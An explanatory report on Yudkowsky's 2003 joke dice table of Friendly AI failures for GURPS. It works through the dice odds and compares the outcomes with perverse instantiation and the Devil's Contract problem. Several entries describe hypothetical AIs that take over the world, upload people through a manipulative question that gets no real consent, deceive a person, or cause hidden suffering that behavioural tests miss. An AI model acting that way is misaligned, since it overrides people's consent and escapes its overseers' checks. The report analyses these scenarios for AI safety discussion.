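# Yudkowsky's Friendly AI Critical Failure Table (2003)

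## What the table is and how its dice rules work

The Friendly AI Critical Failure Table is a joke dice table that Eliezer Yudkowsky sent to the SL4 mailing list on 2 October 2003, in an e-mail titled *HUMOR*. The setting is a tabletop role-playing game in which the players try to build a benevolent superintelligence. If the attempt goes wrong in a particular way, they roll three ten-sided dice, add them up and find the total in a list of 28 outcomes, numbered 3 to 30. In one outcome, the AI takes every spoken request literally and grants it as a wish. In another, people who want a wish granted must post three forms and a $25 fee to Minnesota. The e-mail contained only the table, and linked to a page on the list's wiki that also had rules for how a project ends up having to roll on the table.

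SL4 was short for "Shock Level 4". *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early member, traces the list to Yudkowsky's posts on an older list, Extropians. He argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and he started a separate list for the most shocking material. SL4's main subject was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky signed the e-mail as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* describes as a charity. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

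The joke depends on three terms that SL4's readers already knew. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI, possibly far beyond human ability, whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He had written at length about how to design one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A seed AI is one built to improve its own design repeatedly, so that it grows far beyond what its makers wrote. The Singularity here is the moment when a self-improving AI becomes powerful enough to remake the world.

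About a year before the e-mail, Yudkowsky changed his mind about how dangerous such work was. He had once believed that the Singularity would be too smart to go wrong, provided humanity lived to see it. Even after he took up the problem of Friendly AI, he writes in his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he did not feel that failure was really possible. Then, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that they would have been fatal, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had no code to run, and he thought it would be vain to announce that he had nearly destroyed the world. But he concluded that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI.

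### The game behind the joke

Steve Jackson Games has published GURPS, the Generic Universal Role Playing System, since 1986. Its rules suit any setting, from fantasy to science fiction, which is part of the humour of a GURPS supplement on AI research. Each player controls a character, and a referee, the Game Master, runs the world around them. A character has a number for each skill. To use a skill, the player rolls three six-sided dice and succeeds if the total is equal to or below that number, so lower rolls are better.

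Some rolls count as critical, meaning especially good or especially bad. *GURPS Lite* (Jackson, Haring and Punch, 2004), the free short version of the rules, lists the conditions. A 3 or 4 is always a critical success, a 5 is one at skill 15 or more, and a 6 is one at skill 16 or more. An 18 is always a critical failure. A 17 is a critical failure at skill 15 or below and an ordinary failure above that. Any roll that exceeds the skill by 10 or more is also a critical failure, so a character with skill 5 fails critically on a 15.

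These rules are from the fourth edition of GURPS, which came out ten months after Yudkowsky's e-mail. The difference in editions seems not to matter here, since Steve Jackson Games' *ERRATA* (1996), a list of corrections to the third edition, treats a 17 the same way for missed attacks in combat.

The Game Master normally decides what a critical failure leads to, and *GURPS Lite* advises that a higher roll should bring a worse result. Some activities, such as spellcasting, have a ready-made table instead. *Magic*, an unofficial summary of the spellcasting rules, lists what can happen when a spell backfires. A total of 3 hurts the caster, 10 or 11 produces only a loud noise or a flash of light, 13 makes the spell do the reverse of what the caster wanted, and 18 makes something hostile appear and attack. Yudkowsky's table works the same way, but with a superintelligence in place of the spell.

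### Three skills

The wiki's skill rules survive in *Humor: GURPS Friendly AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong. Characters may learn three new skills. GURPS grades skills by difficulty, and a harder skill takes more of the points a player uses to build a character. The AI skill is Hard and the Seed AI skill is Very Hard, both real GURPS grades. The Friendly AI skill is "Ridiculously Hard", a grade that doesn't exist in GURPS.

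| Skill | Critical failure | Ordinary failure | Ordinary success | Critical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Lose 2d10 years and 2d6 million dollars | Lose 1d6 years and 4d6 hundred thousand dollars | A successful company | A Seed AI roll at AI skill −10 |
| Seed AI, for a character who also has Friendly AI | Lose 4d10 years and 4d6 million dollars | Lose 2d6 years and 8d6 hundred thousand dollars | A Friendly AI roll | A Friendly AI roll with a bonus of 2 |
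| Seed AI, for a character without Friendly AI | As above | As above | The world ends | A Friendly AI roll at Seed AI skill −10 |
| Friendly AI | A roll on the Critical Failure Table | The world ends | A Friendly Singularity | "ooh, that's tough" |

In dice notation, 4d6 means the sum of four six-sided dice, and 2d10 means the sum of two ten-sided dice. The average loss from an ordinary failure at AI is 3.5 years and $1.4 million. Every loss under Seed AI uses twice as many dice as the matching loss under AI, so the average loss from an ordinary failure there is seven years and $2.8 million. A critical failure at Seed AI leads to an average loss of 22 years and $14 million, but it does not destroy the world.

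In the top right cell of the table, a researcher who knows only ordinary AI gets very lucky and may accidentally build a seed AI. The player rolls again with a penalty of 10 to determine the outcome. A critical failure wastes some time and money, and an ordinary failure produces a successful company. A success ends the world, because the researcher has no Friendly AI skill. Only a critical success gives any chance of a good result, by allowing a Friendly AI roll at AI skill −20.

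Almost nobody could attempt that last roll under standard rules, because *GURPS Lite* forbids an attempt when the skill after penalties is below 3, and the character would need an AI skill of 23 to reach that. But a researcher with AI skill 15 has about one chance in 780 of ending the world by accident in a single AI project. The researcher must first roll a critical success, which happens on 10 of the 216 ways three dice can fall. The Seed AI roll is then at skill 5, where the only ordinary success is a 5, which happens on 6 of the 216.

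### The "key strategic points"

Yudkowsky wrote that the skill rules "help illustrate some key strategic points". He did not list these points in the e-mail, but most are easy to infer from the rules.

Most AI projects are harmless. They waste money or start a company, and the outcomes in the table's first row threaten no one unless the project succeeds far beyond its aims.

A character with no Friendly AI skill becomes more dangerous as their Seed AI skill rises. At Seed AI skill 8, an attempt ends the world on 52 of 216 rolls, or 24% of the time. At skill 12, it does so on 156 rolls, or 72% of the time. The less skilled character is safer only because their attempts fail more often. This character resembles Yudkowsky's later description of himself in 1997, when he had a plan for a powerful AI but no working idea of how to make it safe. That comparison is an inference, since he does not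 make it in the e-mail.

Failure at the earlier stages is also survivable, so people can try again. *GURPS Lite* separates tasks that allow repeated attempts, such as picking a lock, from those that allow only one, such as defusing a bomb. Under Yudkowsky's rules, AI and Seed AI allow repeated attempts, but Friendly AI allows only one. For the engineer with skill 8, any single attempt at a seed AI will probably produce nothing, but four attempts carry about a two in three chance of ending the world.

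A character who has the right skill and reaches the right stage can still miss the roll by a single point, and then everyone dies. Yudkowsky seriously believed that getting Friendly AI slightly wrong could be this disastrous. Four months before the joke, he had argued on SL4 against giving an AI the goal of producing happy human faces, voices and body language. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes his objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would seem to work until it was able to replace people with the mannequins.

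### A worked example

Suppose a project has built its seed AI and the lead designer has Friendly AI skill 12. A total of 12 or less on three dice (160 of 216 combinations, or 74%) saves the world, with a Friendly Singularity or better. A total of 13 to 16 (52 combinations, or 24%) is an ordinary failure, which destroys the world. A total of 17 or 18 (4 combinations, or just under 2%) is a critical failure, which leads to the Critical Failure Table.

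With skill 5, only 10 combinations succeed and 186 end the world. The other 20, with totals of 15 or more, lead to the table because they miss the skill by at least 10. The counts for other skill levels follow.

| Friendly AI skill | Success | World ends | Critical Failure Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 156 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 186 | 20 |
| 8 | 56 | 156 | 4 |
| 12 | 160 | 52 | 4 |
| 16 or more | 212 | 3 | 1 |

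A full attempt is less likely to succeed than its last step alone. A designer with skill 12 in both Seed AI and Friendly AI has a 55% chance of creating a Friendly Singularity in one attempt and an 18% chance of destroying the world. In 26% of cases, the attempt fails at the seed AI stage and only wastes time and money. About one attempt in 73 leads to a roll on the table.

### Why the critical failure is milder

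In GURPS, a critical failure is an especially bad result, but in this table an ordinary failure destroys the world and a critical failure usually doesn't. Most of the 28 outcomes leave people alive in a strange world, and several are merely annoying. Entry 22 is an exception, with mass suffering inside the AI that nobody detected. Commenters on the LessWrong post noticed that critical failures were usually milder, and one had "never been sure" whether the results were supposed to be worse than the end of the world.

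Another commenter thought the list looked more like a table of critical successes, and proposed a proper failure in which the AI turns all observable matter into a computer running a simple simulation. The thread also included a suggestion worse than extinction, in which a typing error reverses the sign of whatever the AI values and the AI fills the universe with suffering beings. Nothing on Yudkowsky's table is nearly that bad, so it is not a list of the worst things that could happen.

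The dice rules do not support reading the table as a success table. In GURPS, a more skilled character gets more critical successes, but the chance of reaching this table falls with skill, from 56 in 216 at skill 3 to 1 in 216 at skill 16. The wiki rules have a separate line for a critical success, where Yudkowsky gives only a shrug.

One commenter offered a more interesting defence, arguing that a builder has to know part of the work to fail this way. On this view, someone who knows nothing destroys the world, while someone who gets most of it right but slips on a detail ends up with an AI that is "being weird". The rules partly support this, since a character without the Friendly AI skill who has an ordinary success at Seed AI never rolls for Friendliness, and everyone who reaches the table has built a working seed AI.

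But the same is true of everyone who fails the Friendly AI roll in the ordinary way. Among characters who get to roll, the least skilled land on the table most often. At skill 5, missing by 1 to 9 ends the world, while missing by 10 or more leads to the table. Even a character with Seed AI skill 13 and no Friendly AI skill can get there. After a critical success, that character rolls for Friendliness at skill 3 and has a 26% chance of reaching the table. The commenter's story is a reasonable account of many of the outcomes, but it doesn't match how the rules determine who reaches the table.

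More likely, some of the 28 entries do not end the world because the table is a joke and also, nominally, a game. If they all did, it would not be funny and play could not continue. Not every result on the GURPS spell table is a disaster either, and the most common are a bang and a flash. Yudkowsky also ignored the guideline that higher rolls should be worse, since a 29 on his table means that everyone wakes up.

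### The two versions and their odds

A later version of the wiki text, which the LessWrong post reproduces, uses six six-sided dice and has 31 entries, numbered 6 to 36. The three new entries are an AI that treats every object as a Rubik's Cube, an "Overly Friendly AI" that keeps offering to help, and a bare link to a web page. Two old entries near the middle, one about hidden suffering and one in which the AI adopts the morality of bonobos, also swapped places.

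Three ten-sided dice give 28 possible totals and six six-sided dice give 31, so the new dice made room for three additions. The new dice also fit GURPS better, since the game uses only six-sided dice. One commenter on the LessWrong post pretended to be enraged by the ten-sided dice in the skill rules. It is unknown whether the extra room or the fit with GURPS prompted the change.

In both versions, totals in the middle come up far more often than those at the ends because more combinations of dice add up to them. With three ten-sided dice, totals of 16 and 17 each come up 7.5% of the time. At 16 the AI explodes, hurting anyone within 30 metres, and at 17 it announces a transformation of the Earth, after which nothing seems to happen. A total of 3, which gives the literal wishes, comes up once in 1,000 rolls. With six six-sided dice, the most common total is 21, at 9.3%, and the AI carries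 out whatever the United Nations General Assembly votes for. Literal wishes move to 6, which requires six ones and comes up once in 46,656 rolls. For the designer with Friendly AI skill 12, the chance of ending up with literal wishes falls from one in 54,000 with the ten-sided dice to about one in 2.5 million with the six-sided dice.

The swap doubled the chance of rolling the entry about hidden suffering, from 4.5% to 9%. The entry is number 22 in both versions, but 22 is some way from the middle of the first range and next to the middle of the second. A LessWrong commenter who found that the likeliest results, around 21, "aren't really that bad" made an exception for this entry.

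Nobody seems to have recorded who made these changes. On a commentary page of the same wiki, Robin Lee Powell, OlieNcLean and some anonymous visitors suggested new entries, and Starglider added remarks, but this doesn't show that any of them edited the table. The date is also uncertain, though the file name of the linked web page includes "2005", so that entry probably dates from about then or later. Whoever revised the table left the skill rules alone, so skill rolls still use three ten-sided dice. It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky ever put the table on his own website. The only address his e-mail gave for it was on the SL4 wiki.

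## The outcomes, grouped by what goes wrong

Yudkowsky listed his 28 outcomes in no obvious order. This report groups them by the part of the project that fails, though a few would fit in more than one group.

| What goes wrong | Entries | Chance per 1,000 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| The way people make wishes or the AI grants them | 3, 14, 20, 23, 24, 27 | 207 |
| Whose will counts | 5, 13, 15, 18, 25 | 236 |
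| A wrong model of people, or human traits copied too well | 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 19, 21, 26 | 318 |
| Suffering inside the machine | 22 | 45 |
| The world becomes fiction, or proves to be fiction | 4, 6, 8, 28, 29 | 43 |
| Anticlimax and dice jokes | 16, 17, 30 | 151 |

### The AI as operating system

Many of the entries assume that a successful AI would control nearly everything and use that control to give people what they want. SL4's readers knew this idea from *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky called it the Sysop (system operator) Scenario. The Sysop would control all the matter in the solar system, and later all of human space, the way an operating system controls what each program on a computer may do.

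Yudkowsky expected the AI to develop nanotechnology by the fastest available route, become the Sysop, and sweep the Earth with "nanobots, femtobots, Planckbots", or whatever the smallest possible machines turned out to be. It would then offer everyone alive a choice between staying on Old Earth and uploading, which meant having their minds run on computers instead of brains. Those who uploaded would each receive a six-billionth of the solar system. They could do as they liked with their share, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

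Yudkowsky favoured a single operating system because he worried about what would happen if many AIs each ran a territory under their own rules. He thought that sooner or later one of them would attack and take over everyone without good defences. And if defence proved stronger than attack, nobody could rescue the victims of a territory whose rulers tortured them. He called the scenario his personal opinion and left the decision to the AI. It was based on respect for what each person wants, an idea he called "volition-based Friendliness" and still described in June 2002 as the best model of morality he had.

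### Wishes

In the first group, the AI can grant wishes, but the way it grants them is flawed. Entry 3, in which it takes wishes literally, is tied for the least likely result on the table. In entry 14, the AI grants wishes only to people who believe in it, and never in a way that would give sceptics blatant evidence, so a sceptic could not tell a granted wish from luck. In entry 20, it works properly for an hour and then stops responding. The wishes from that hour stay in force, so the people who made them shape the future, and nobody can wish a mistake undone. In entry 23, the AI is only reluctant, and people have to flatter and nag it.

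Entry 27 is the Minnesota bureaucracy, with three forms, a $25 fee and a 30-day review period. It is funnier next to *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky imagined perfect software with a user interface "both telepathic and precognitive". He also dismissed the fear that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity, because a superintelligent Friendly AI "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own".

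Entry 24 is the most elaborate of the wish entries. It depends on the idea that an AI could work out what people would want, or would say, without asking them. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a version of this in which an AI past a certain level of intelligence would know what its programmers were going to tell it, so hearing it from them would add no information. If they would have given an instruction for valid reasons, the AI would obey this "subjunctive instruction" as though they had given it. Yudkowsky admitted that this behaviour would be annoying in a human, since no human can predict another well enough to skip asking, but he thought a sufficiently advanced AI could predict people that well.

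In this entry, the AI finds out what people wish for by asking them about something else. It tells you about a group of !Kung, a people of southern Africa, who are suffering from various diseases. The AI could cure them, but its robots carry video cameras, which these !Kung have never heard of. It has calculated that if it told them about the cameras, they would be terrified of losing their souls and would rather die than have the cameras near them, but that they would almost certainly come to see in time that cameras are harmless. It can't send any robots until someone settles the moral question, so it asks you whether it would be humane to give them medical help despite a fear they would have but don't yet have.

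If you say yes, you are "quietly, seamlessly, invisibly uploaded".

The question was about you, and although Yudkowsky doesn't spell out the correspondences, they are fairly clear. You are the patient, and ageing and death are presumably the disease. The cameras stand for uploading, which many people would fear as the loss of their soul or self. The AI expects that you would refuse if it asked you directly, but that you would eventually get over this fear. By saying yes, you endorsed the rule that a doctor may override a fear of this kind, and the AI applies that rule to you. The entry doesn't mention what happens to people who say no.

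The AI here respects your opinion more than if it uploaded you without asking, but it doesn't have your consent, because you didn't know what you were agreeing to. People also think others should put up with things they would not accept for themselves. In an April 2002 mailing-list exchange, someone described an AI that uploads all of humanity so smoothly that nobody notices. Yudkowsky replied that any superintelligence could do this, but that doing it to unwilling people "violates Friendliness". Corbin (2002), in *Definitions of friendliness?*, objected that everyone would be better off uploaded, "whether they realize it or not", because at the very least they would keep the life they already had, with no risk of it ending and probably fewer annoyances such as red lights on the way to work. Yudkowsky answered that this would be "friendly but not Friendly". The AI in entry 24 reaches the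 same result as Corbin's benevolent AI, but first asks a question that doesn't obtain real consent.

Readers of the LessWrong post tried to find a better answer. One suggested robots that work without vision, or with lensless imaging. Another wanted to train outsiders and send them in to the tribe as doctors, and was told that this "breaks the allegory". The objection is correct about the story, but it also exposes a weakness in the AI's method. People who don't know that the tribe is an allegory will naturally look for a practical way round the cameras, and it is hard to say what the AI should infer from that about their wishes on uploading.

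### Whose will counts

An AI that carries out wishes perfectly still has to know whose wishes to carry out. In a May 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI should stand for the human species and not for "any one individual or civilization". He thought finding a fair way to do this was relatively easy, and that the hard part was designing an AI that worked at all. Most of the AIs in the second group seem to work well enough but fail at the part he thought was easy, because they take their orders from the wrong source.

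Entry 13 is a lottery for absolute ruler of the world, in which all six billion people then alive, including infants, have an equal chance. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that neither a person nor a civilisation should leave "a permanent impress on the next billion years". A fair draw doesn't address that concern, because it still makes one person a dictator.

In entry 18, the AI does whatever a majority of the United Nations General Assembly votes for, "obeying the spirit as well as the letter", so it avoids the problem of interpretation that makes entry 3 dangerous. But each member state has one vote whatever its population, so governments that represent a small minority of humanity could tell the AI what to do. Hibbard had wanted a public movement to push for government regulation of powerful AIs' values, because he expected corporations to build AIs that pursued profit and governments to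 build AIs that pursued political and military power. Yudkowsky answered that people who fought over an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because they would not know how to make the AI do what they meant. Entry 18 could be a dig at Hibbard's position, though Yudkowsky names no target in it.

Entry 5 extends the vote to animals, plants and complex machines, "in their current forms". Plants would presumably outvote humans every time. On the wiki's commentary page, which the LessWrong post also reproduces, a visitor signing as "observer" took the idea further and suggested an AI that is Friendly to every mind that could possibly exist, without favoring those that already exist. It painlessly kills everyone and uses the matter to make minds that need few resources to run and are easy to please.

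In entry 15, everyone gets "root privileges on the system", and then the "Core Wars" begin. Root privileges are an administrator's unrestricted rights over a computer. Nobody has them in the Sysop Scenario, which is why the operating system can stop the laser. In entry 15, six billion people can each rewrite the world, including one another. A LessWrong commenter who imagined a table of critical *successes* put the same outcome, without the wars, first.

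In entry 25, the AI consults only you. It tells you that you are the only conscious person in the world and that the rest are zombies, which in philosophy are beings that act like people but experience nothing. It then asks what you would like done with them. It is unclear from the entry whether the AI is right. One commenter suspected that the AI was telling everyone else the same thing. Another thought that it might be telling the truth, if it had given each person a separate world.

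### People misunderstood, or copied too well

The third group is the largest, with eight entries and almost a third of all rolls. Some of its AIs misread people. In entry 7, the AI treats people as they *expect* to be treated instead of how they want to be treated, which would be bad for anyone who had learned about AI from *Terminator 2*. In entry 10, it fixes on an odd subculture and spreads it across all of human space. The examples are furry fandom, pornographic anime and Goth, and for Goth Yudkowsky referred readers to Nikolai Kingsley. A LessWrong commenter who looked for Kingsley's text found that most of his work had vanished along with old personal web servers.

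The AI in entry 26 never hurts anyone, whatever they have done, because it counts pain as bad in every case. It punishes disruptive behaviour with tickling and extra homework. Yudkowsky was at least half on its side. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had summed up Friendliness as including the end of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he had written that he had never heard a good argument for pain. The AI has dealt with the pain and kept the coercion, and it treats adults as schoolchildren. (The homework may be for the stupidity.)

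Three entries in this group use the word "humane". On SL4, human morality meant what people actually believe, with all its faults, and humane morality also included their ability to see those faults and improve. In the reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky pointed out that neither women nor black people could vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and that people of the future would almost certainly consider his own generation barbarians too. He therefore wanted to give an AI the capacity for moral growth rather than "a morality frozen in time". Yudkowsky's glossary entry *Friendly AI*, last updated in 2015, still defines the term by "some idealized version of humane values".

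In entry 19, this capacity for improvement goes too far. The AI starts with a humane morality extrapolated from the human species. Judging the past by that morality, it decides that Earth's history would have been "kinder and gentler" if intelligence had evolved from bonobos instead of australopithecines, the extinct apes from which humans descend. Its own values came from humans, so it sees human ancestry as an error in the chain of causes that produced it. It corrects the error by working out its morality again as though its makers had descended from bonobos. The result is "bonobone" morality, a term formed from "bonobo" as "humane" is from "human", which requires people to make all social decisions through group sex.

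Each step uses an ability Yudkowsky wanted an AI to have. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an ideal AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong, and that would redesign itself if someone found a better philosophy. The AI's opinion of evolution also resembles Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky (2006) said in a talk that "darkness is carved into our genes", and that people should do better by any minds they create.

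The AI's mistake is to treat its ancestry like a programming error. A programmer's slip is an error because the programmer intended something else, but evolution has no intentions. The AI preferred bonobos because they seemed kinder by humane standards, but the correction removes those standards, and with them the AI's reason for making the change.

The other two "humane" entries are simpler. In entry 12, the AI has absorbed the human sense of humour and become a practical joker. It intends to make the most of the first few hours, when nobody knows that a Singularity has happened. In entry 21, the AI has absorbed romance and is desperately in love with everyone. Yudkowsky had warned that Friendly AI did not have to mean copying "the human friendship instincts", and these two AIs have copied even less suitable instincts. In entry 9, the AI gives up improving itself and looks for a way to become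 a flesh-and-blood human. In entry 11, the project tries to build an AI that represents the species but produces the perfect girlfriend or boyfriend, whose gender and sexual orientation the players determine at random.

### Suffering inside the machine

Entry 22 is the only one in its group. The AI had qualia, the felt qualities of experience, throughout its childhood, and it felt unbearable suffering each time the programmers gave it what they thought was simple negative feedback. It also learned about social life by imagining people who were themselves conscious, "albeit simple", and who each died when the AI stopped imagining them. They outnumbered all the humans who have ever lived by a factor of a thousand, which makes about 100 trillion deaths if some 100 billion humans have been born. This is the only entry with nothing comic in it until the last sentence, which reads, "Aside from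 that, everything worked fine."

That last sentence is a joke, but it describes the failure exactly. The AI treats living humans well, so no test of its behaviour towards them would reveal the problem. The programmers have also done what the Sysop was supposed to prevent. In Yudkowsky's scenario, this operating system would keep a presence on Old Earth partly so that nobody could create "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

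Yudkowsky later discussed both harms seriously. In the 2006 talk, he advised against building an AI that combines pleasure and pain reinforcement with a complex model of itself, unless its makers were ready to take full responsibility for creating a person. He considered this combination a warning sign, not proof that such a system would feel anything. He hoped to build a powerful intelligence that was not a person, but was unsure whether that was possible.

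Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* discusses the imagined people, a problem later writers call mind crime. The most accurate way to predict what someone will do may be to run a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person. A good enough model of Yudkowsky, if asked, would reply that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons he would. He thought a powerful enough mind would probably create such a person automatically whenever it tried to model a human as accurately as it could, unless it had some reason not to.

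That argument covers highly detailed models. Entry 22 goes further, because its victims are simple and the AI imagines them only briefly. The entry also states, without arguing for it, that the AI and the people it imagined were conscious. Someone who believes that software cannot feel anything would consider the AI in entry 22 a working Friendly AI.

### The world as fiction

In the fifth group, people lose ordinary reality or find that it was never real. The AI moves all of humanity into a virtual world based on a random fantasy novel, television show or video game (entry 4). It dissolves the borders between people and sucks their souls into "a gigantic swirly red sphere in low Earth orbit" (entry 8). It discovers that the universe is a webcomic in a higher dimension, and the fourth wall breaks (entry 6). Entry 29 reads, in full, "Everyone wakes up." In these last two entries, the AI may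 have done nothing wrong, since the world could have been a comic or a dream all along.

In entry 28, the programmers, and anyone else who could explain events, end up frozen in time or stuck somewhere they can only watch. For everyone else, magic, alchemy and psychic powers begin to work, and role-playing gamers gain the abilities of their favourite characters. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had already said he wanted an AI that could cope with any possibility humans can imagine, and his examples included psychic powers and "fairies in the garden".

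Yudkowsky did not think the future would resemble a story. In the same work he praised *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's 1997 novel about a civilisation of uploaded minds, as one of the most original futures in science fiction, but he doubted that anything like it would happen because "it doesn't seem strange enough to represent a real future". The worlds in this group are more familiar than Egan's, and one of them is taken from television.

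Robin Lee Powell suggested another outcome of this kind on the wiki's commentary page. The AI concludes that the universe is a simulation and worries that the simulation's makers will switch it off if it takes too many resources to run. Intelligence seems to use the most resources, so the AI forbids any substantial increase in intelligence, including its own, and allows no more births. Starglider asked whether this would be a failure if the AI were right.

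### Anticlimaxes

The two most likely results on the table are anticlimaxes. In entry 16, the AI explodes for 2d10 damage, an average of 11 points, while an ordinary GURPS character has 10 hit points. In entry 17, the AI announces that its "femtobots" will permeate the Earth in seven minutes, but when the time is up nothing happens, "as best as anyone can determine". SL4's readers would have recognised the idea of an AI spreading across the Earth from the Sysop Scenario, though the entry omits that scenario's offer to humanity.

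Entry 17 leaves open whether anything happened. If the femtobots uploaded everyone seamlessly, the world would look the same afterwards. The man who raised seamless uploading in 2002 saw a flaw in the idea, because AI researchers inside the simulation would wonder why their own Singularity never came. Yudkowsky replied, "Suuure AI has stagnated for fifty years."

Under entry 30, the players roll twice more and ignore any further 30s. They then have to work out how both results can be true, for instance how an AI that has exploded can also be in love with everyone.

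### What the revised version changed

The later wiki text keeps the original entries but uses six six-sided dice instead of three ten-sided dice, which favours middle totals more strongly. The fiction group, whose entries are all near the ends, drops from 43 rolls in 1,000 to about 7. The "whose will counts" group becomes the largest, at 240 rolls in 1,000. Entry 22 gains the most, with its chance doubling to 9.0%. The bonobo entry, which swapped places with it, falls from 6.9% to 6.1%.

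The three added entries together come up on about 3% of rolls. One is the Rubik's Cube AI. Another is the "Overly Friendly AI", which consists only of its name and two lines of chatter, "Hey guys, what's going on? Can I help?" It would fit among the human traits copied too well, and its name plays on the capital F in "Friendly AI", since this AI is friendly in the everyday sense. The third is an unexplained link to a page on a website in the name of Larry Carlson. The link had stopped working by the time LessWrong readers tried it, and one of them supplied another.

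## How the table compares with literal wishes and perverse instantiation

Readers usually group the table with stories about wishes that come true in the wrong way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the AI version of those stories "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* explains the term as an AI satisfying its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it.

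In one of Bostrom's examples, the goal is to make people smile. The programmers probably imagine an AI that tells good jokes, but the AI could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, which takes less work. John Danaher's summary for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, covers some obvious fixes Bostrom considers and how the AI could get around them. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on. Such methods don't occur to the programmers because of human habits of thought, which the AI may not share.

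The definition has three conditions: somebody gives the AI a goal, the AI satisfies the goal as stated, and the way it does so violates what that person meant. An AI that breaks down doesn't meet the second condition, and one that does just what its makers meant doesn't meet the third, however bad the result.

### Eight entries against the definition

Yudkowsky rarely mentions what goal the project gave its AI, so the second column here is partly guesswork.

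| Entry | Likely goal | Does the AI satisfy it? | Does its method violate the intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: literal wishes | Grant people's requests | Yes | Yes |
| 5: votes for plants and machines | Follow the will of the majority | Yes | Yes |
| 26: tickling and homework | Never hurt anyone | Yes | Doubtful |
| 18: rule by the UN General Assembly | Carry out what the Assembly approves | Yes | No |
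| 16: explosion | Unknown | No | – |
| 17: femtobots with no visible effect | Spread through the Earth | Apparently not | – |
| 20: silence after an hour | Grant people's wishes | For one hour | No |
| 22: hidden suffering | Treat people well | Yes | No, the harm is a side effect |

Entry 5 fits best. Yudkowsky put "will of the majority" in quotation marks, as if someone had written the phrase into a specification without saying whose majority it meant. Entry 3 also fits when somebody makes a wish and gets the literal version, but the AI in that entry also grants requests that nobody meant as wishes. If a person tells a friend to get lost, the AI's first mistake is to treat the remark as a goal it has been given.

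Entry 26 is a less clear case. The AI understands "no pain" much as its makers would have, and Yudkowsky himself wanted to end involuntary pain. The AI's way of keeping order without pain is odd, but an instruction never to hurt anyone doesn't specify how to keep order.

In entry 18, the AI follows both the letter and the spirit of each request, so the Assembly gets what it asks for, and the failure is that the AI has the wrong master. The entry could still count as perverse instantiation if the makers had told the AI to do what humanity wants and it took the Assembly for humanity, but nothing in the entry suggests this. Readers could make almost any bad outcome count as perverse instantiation by inventing a suitable instruction for it.

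The AIs in entries 16, 17 and 20 malfunction, or seem to, and so miss the second condition.

The suffering in entry 22 happens while the AI is growing up and isn't a means to any of its goals. Bostrom puts this sort of harm in a separate category, mind crime. The entry also reverses Yudkowsky's earlier view. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued that feedback doesn't need pain, because an AI that trips on a banana peel can reason about what distracted it and give that process less weight next time. The programmers in entry 22 thought they were giving painless "simple negative feedback" of this kind, but it caused suffering.

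The usual classification is right about two entries and arguably a third. Together, entries 3, 5 and 26 come up on 22 of every 1,000 rolls in the first version and about 3 of every 1,000 in the revised one. The literal wish is the first outcome on the list, which may be why people remember the whole table as a list of literal wishes.

Even these three are mostly milder than what Bostrom had in mind. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* classes the idea as a type of malignant failure. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on the book, defines a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction and allows no second try. The closest match in GURPS Friendly AI is probably the ordinary failure that ends the world, which the rules don't describe further.

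### Devil's Contracts and failures of Friendliness

Yudkowsky was impatient with literal-wish stories well before he wrote the joke. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he called them the Devil's Contract problem, after old tales in which a djinn or the Devil follows the wording of a bargain but ruins the person who made it. He complained in the glossary that people raised the problem "far too often given its relative severity and probability".

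He pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. Readings in a compact cluster near the centre fulfil both the letter and the spirit of the wish, while those at the edges fulfil only the letter. An AI could end up at the edges in two ways. In the "diabolic" version, it has wishes of its own and resents taking orders, so it picks the reading that suits it. For example, a man who asks for renewed youth turns into a baby. In the "golemic" version, it can't tell better readings from worse ones, so it picks more or less at random. He borrowed his examples from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which golems dig ditches ten miles long or polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

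The AI in entry 3 is golemic, since it shows no sign of malice. The AI in entry 23, which people have to flatter and nag, is a comic variant of the diabolic kind. It dislikes taking orders but eventually grants the wish.

Yudkowsky thought most of the diabolic stories were anthropomorphic, because resentment is a product of human evolution and an AI would have no reason to feel it. He also thought ordinary decisions showed how to avoid the whole problem, since people who decide to cross a street don't worry that they will misread their own decision and pave the street over. He concluded that programmers should stop refining the wording of their orders and instead give the AI whatever in themselves produced the wish, so that it would form the same wish on its own.

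*Creating Friendly AI* also has several sections labelled "FoF", for "failure of Friendliness". In wireheading, an AI comes to value the signal that it has succeeded more than the success itself. In "autonomic blindness", it does something terrible through thousands of tiny decisions, each too small for it to check. The "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards a goal destroys the point of the goal, is the closest to perverse instantiation. For example, an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into a computer to work on it, killing everyone.

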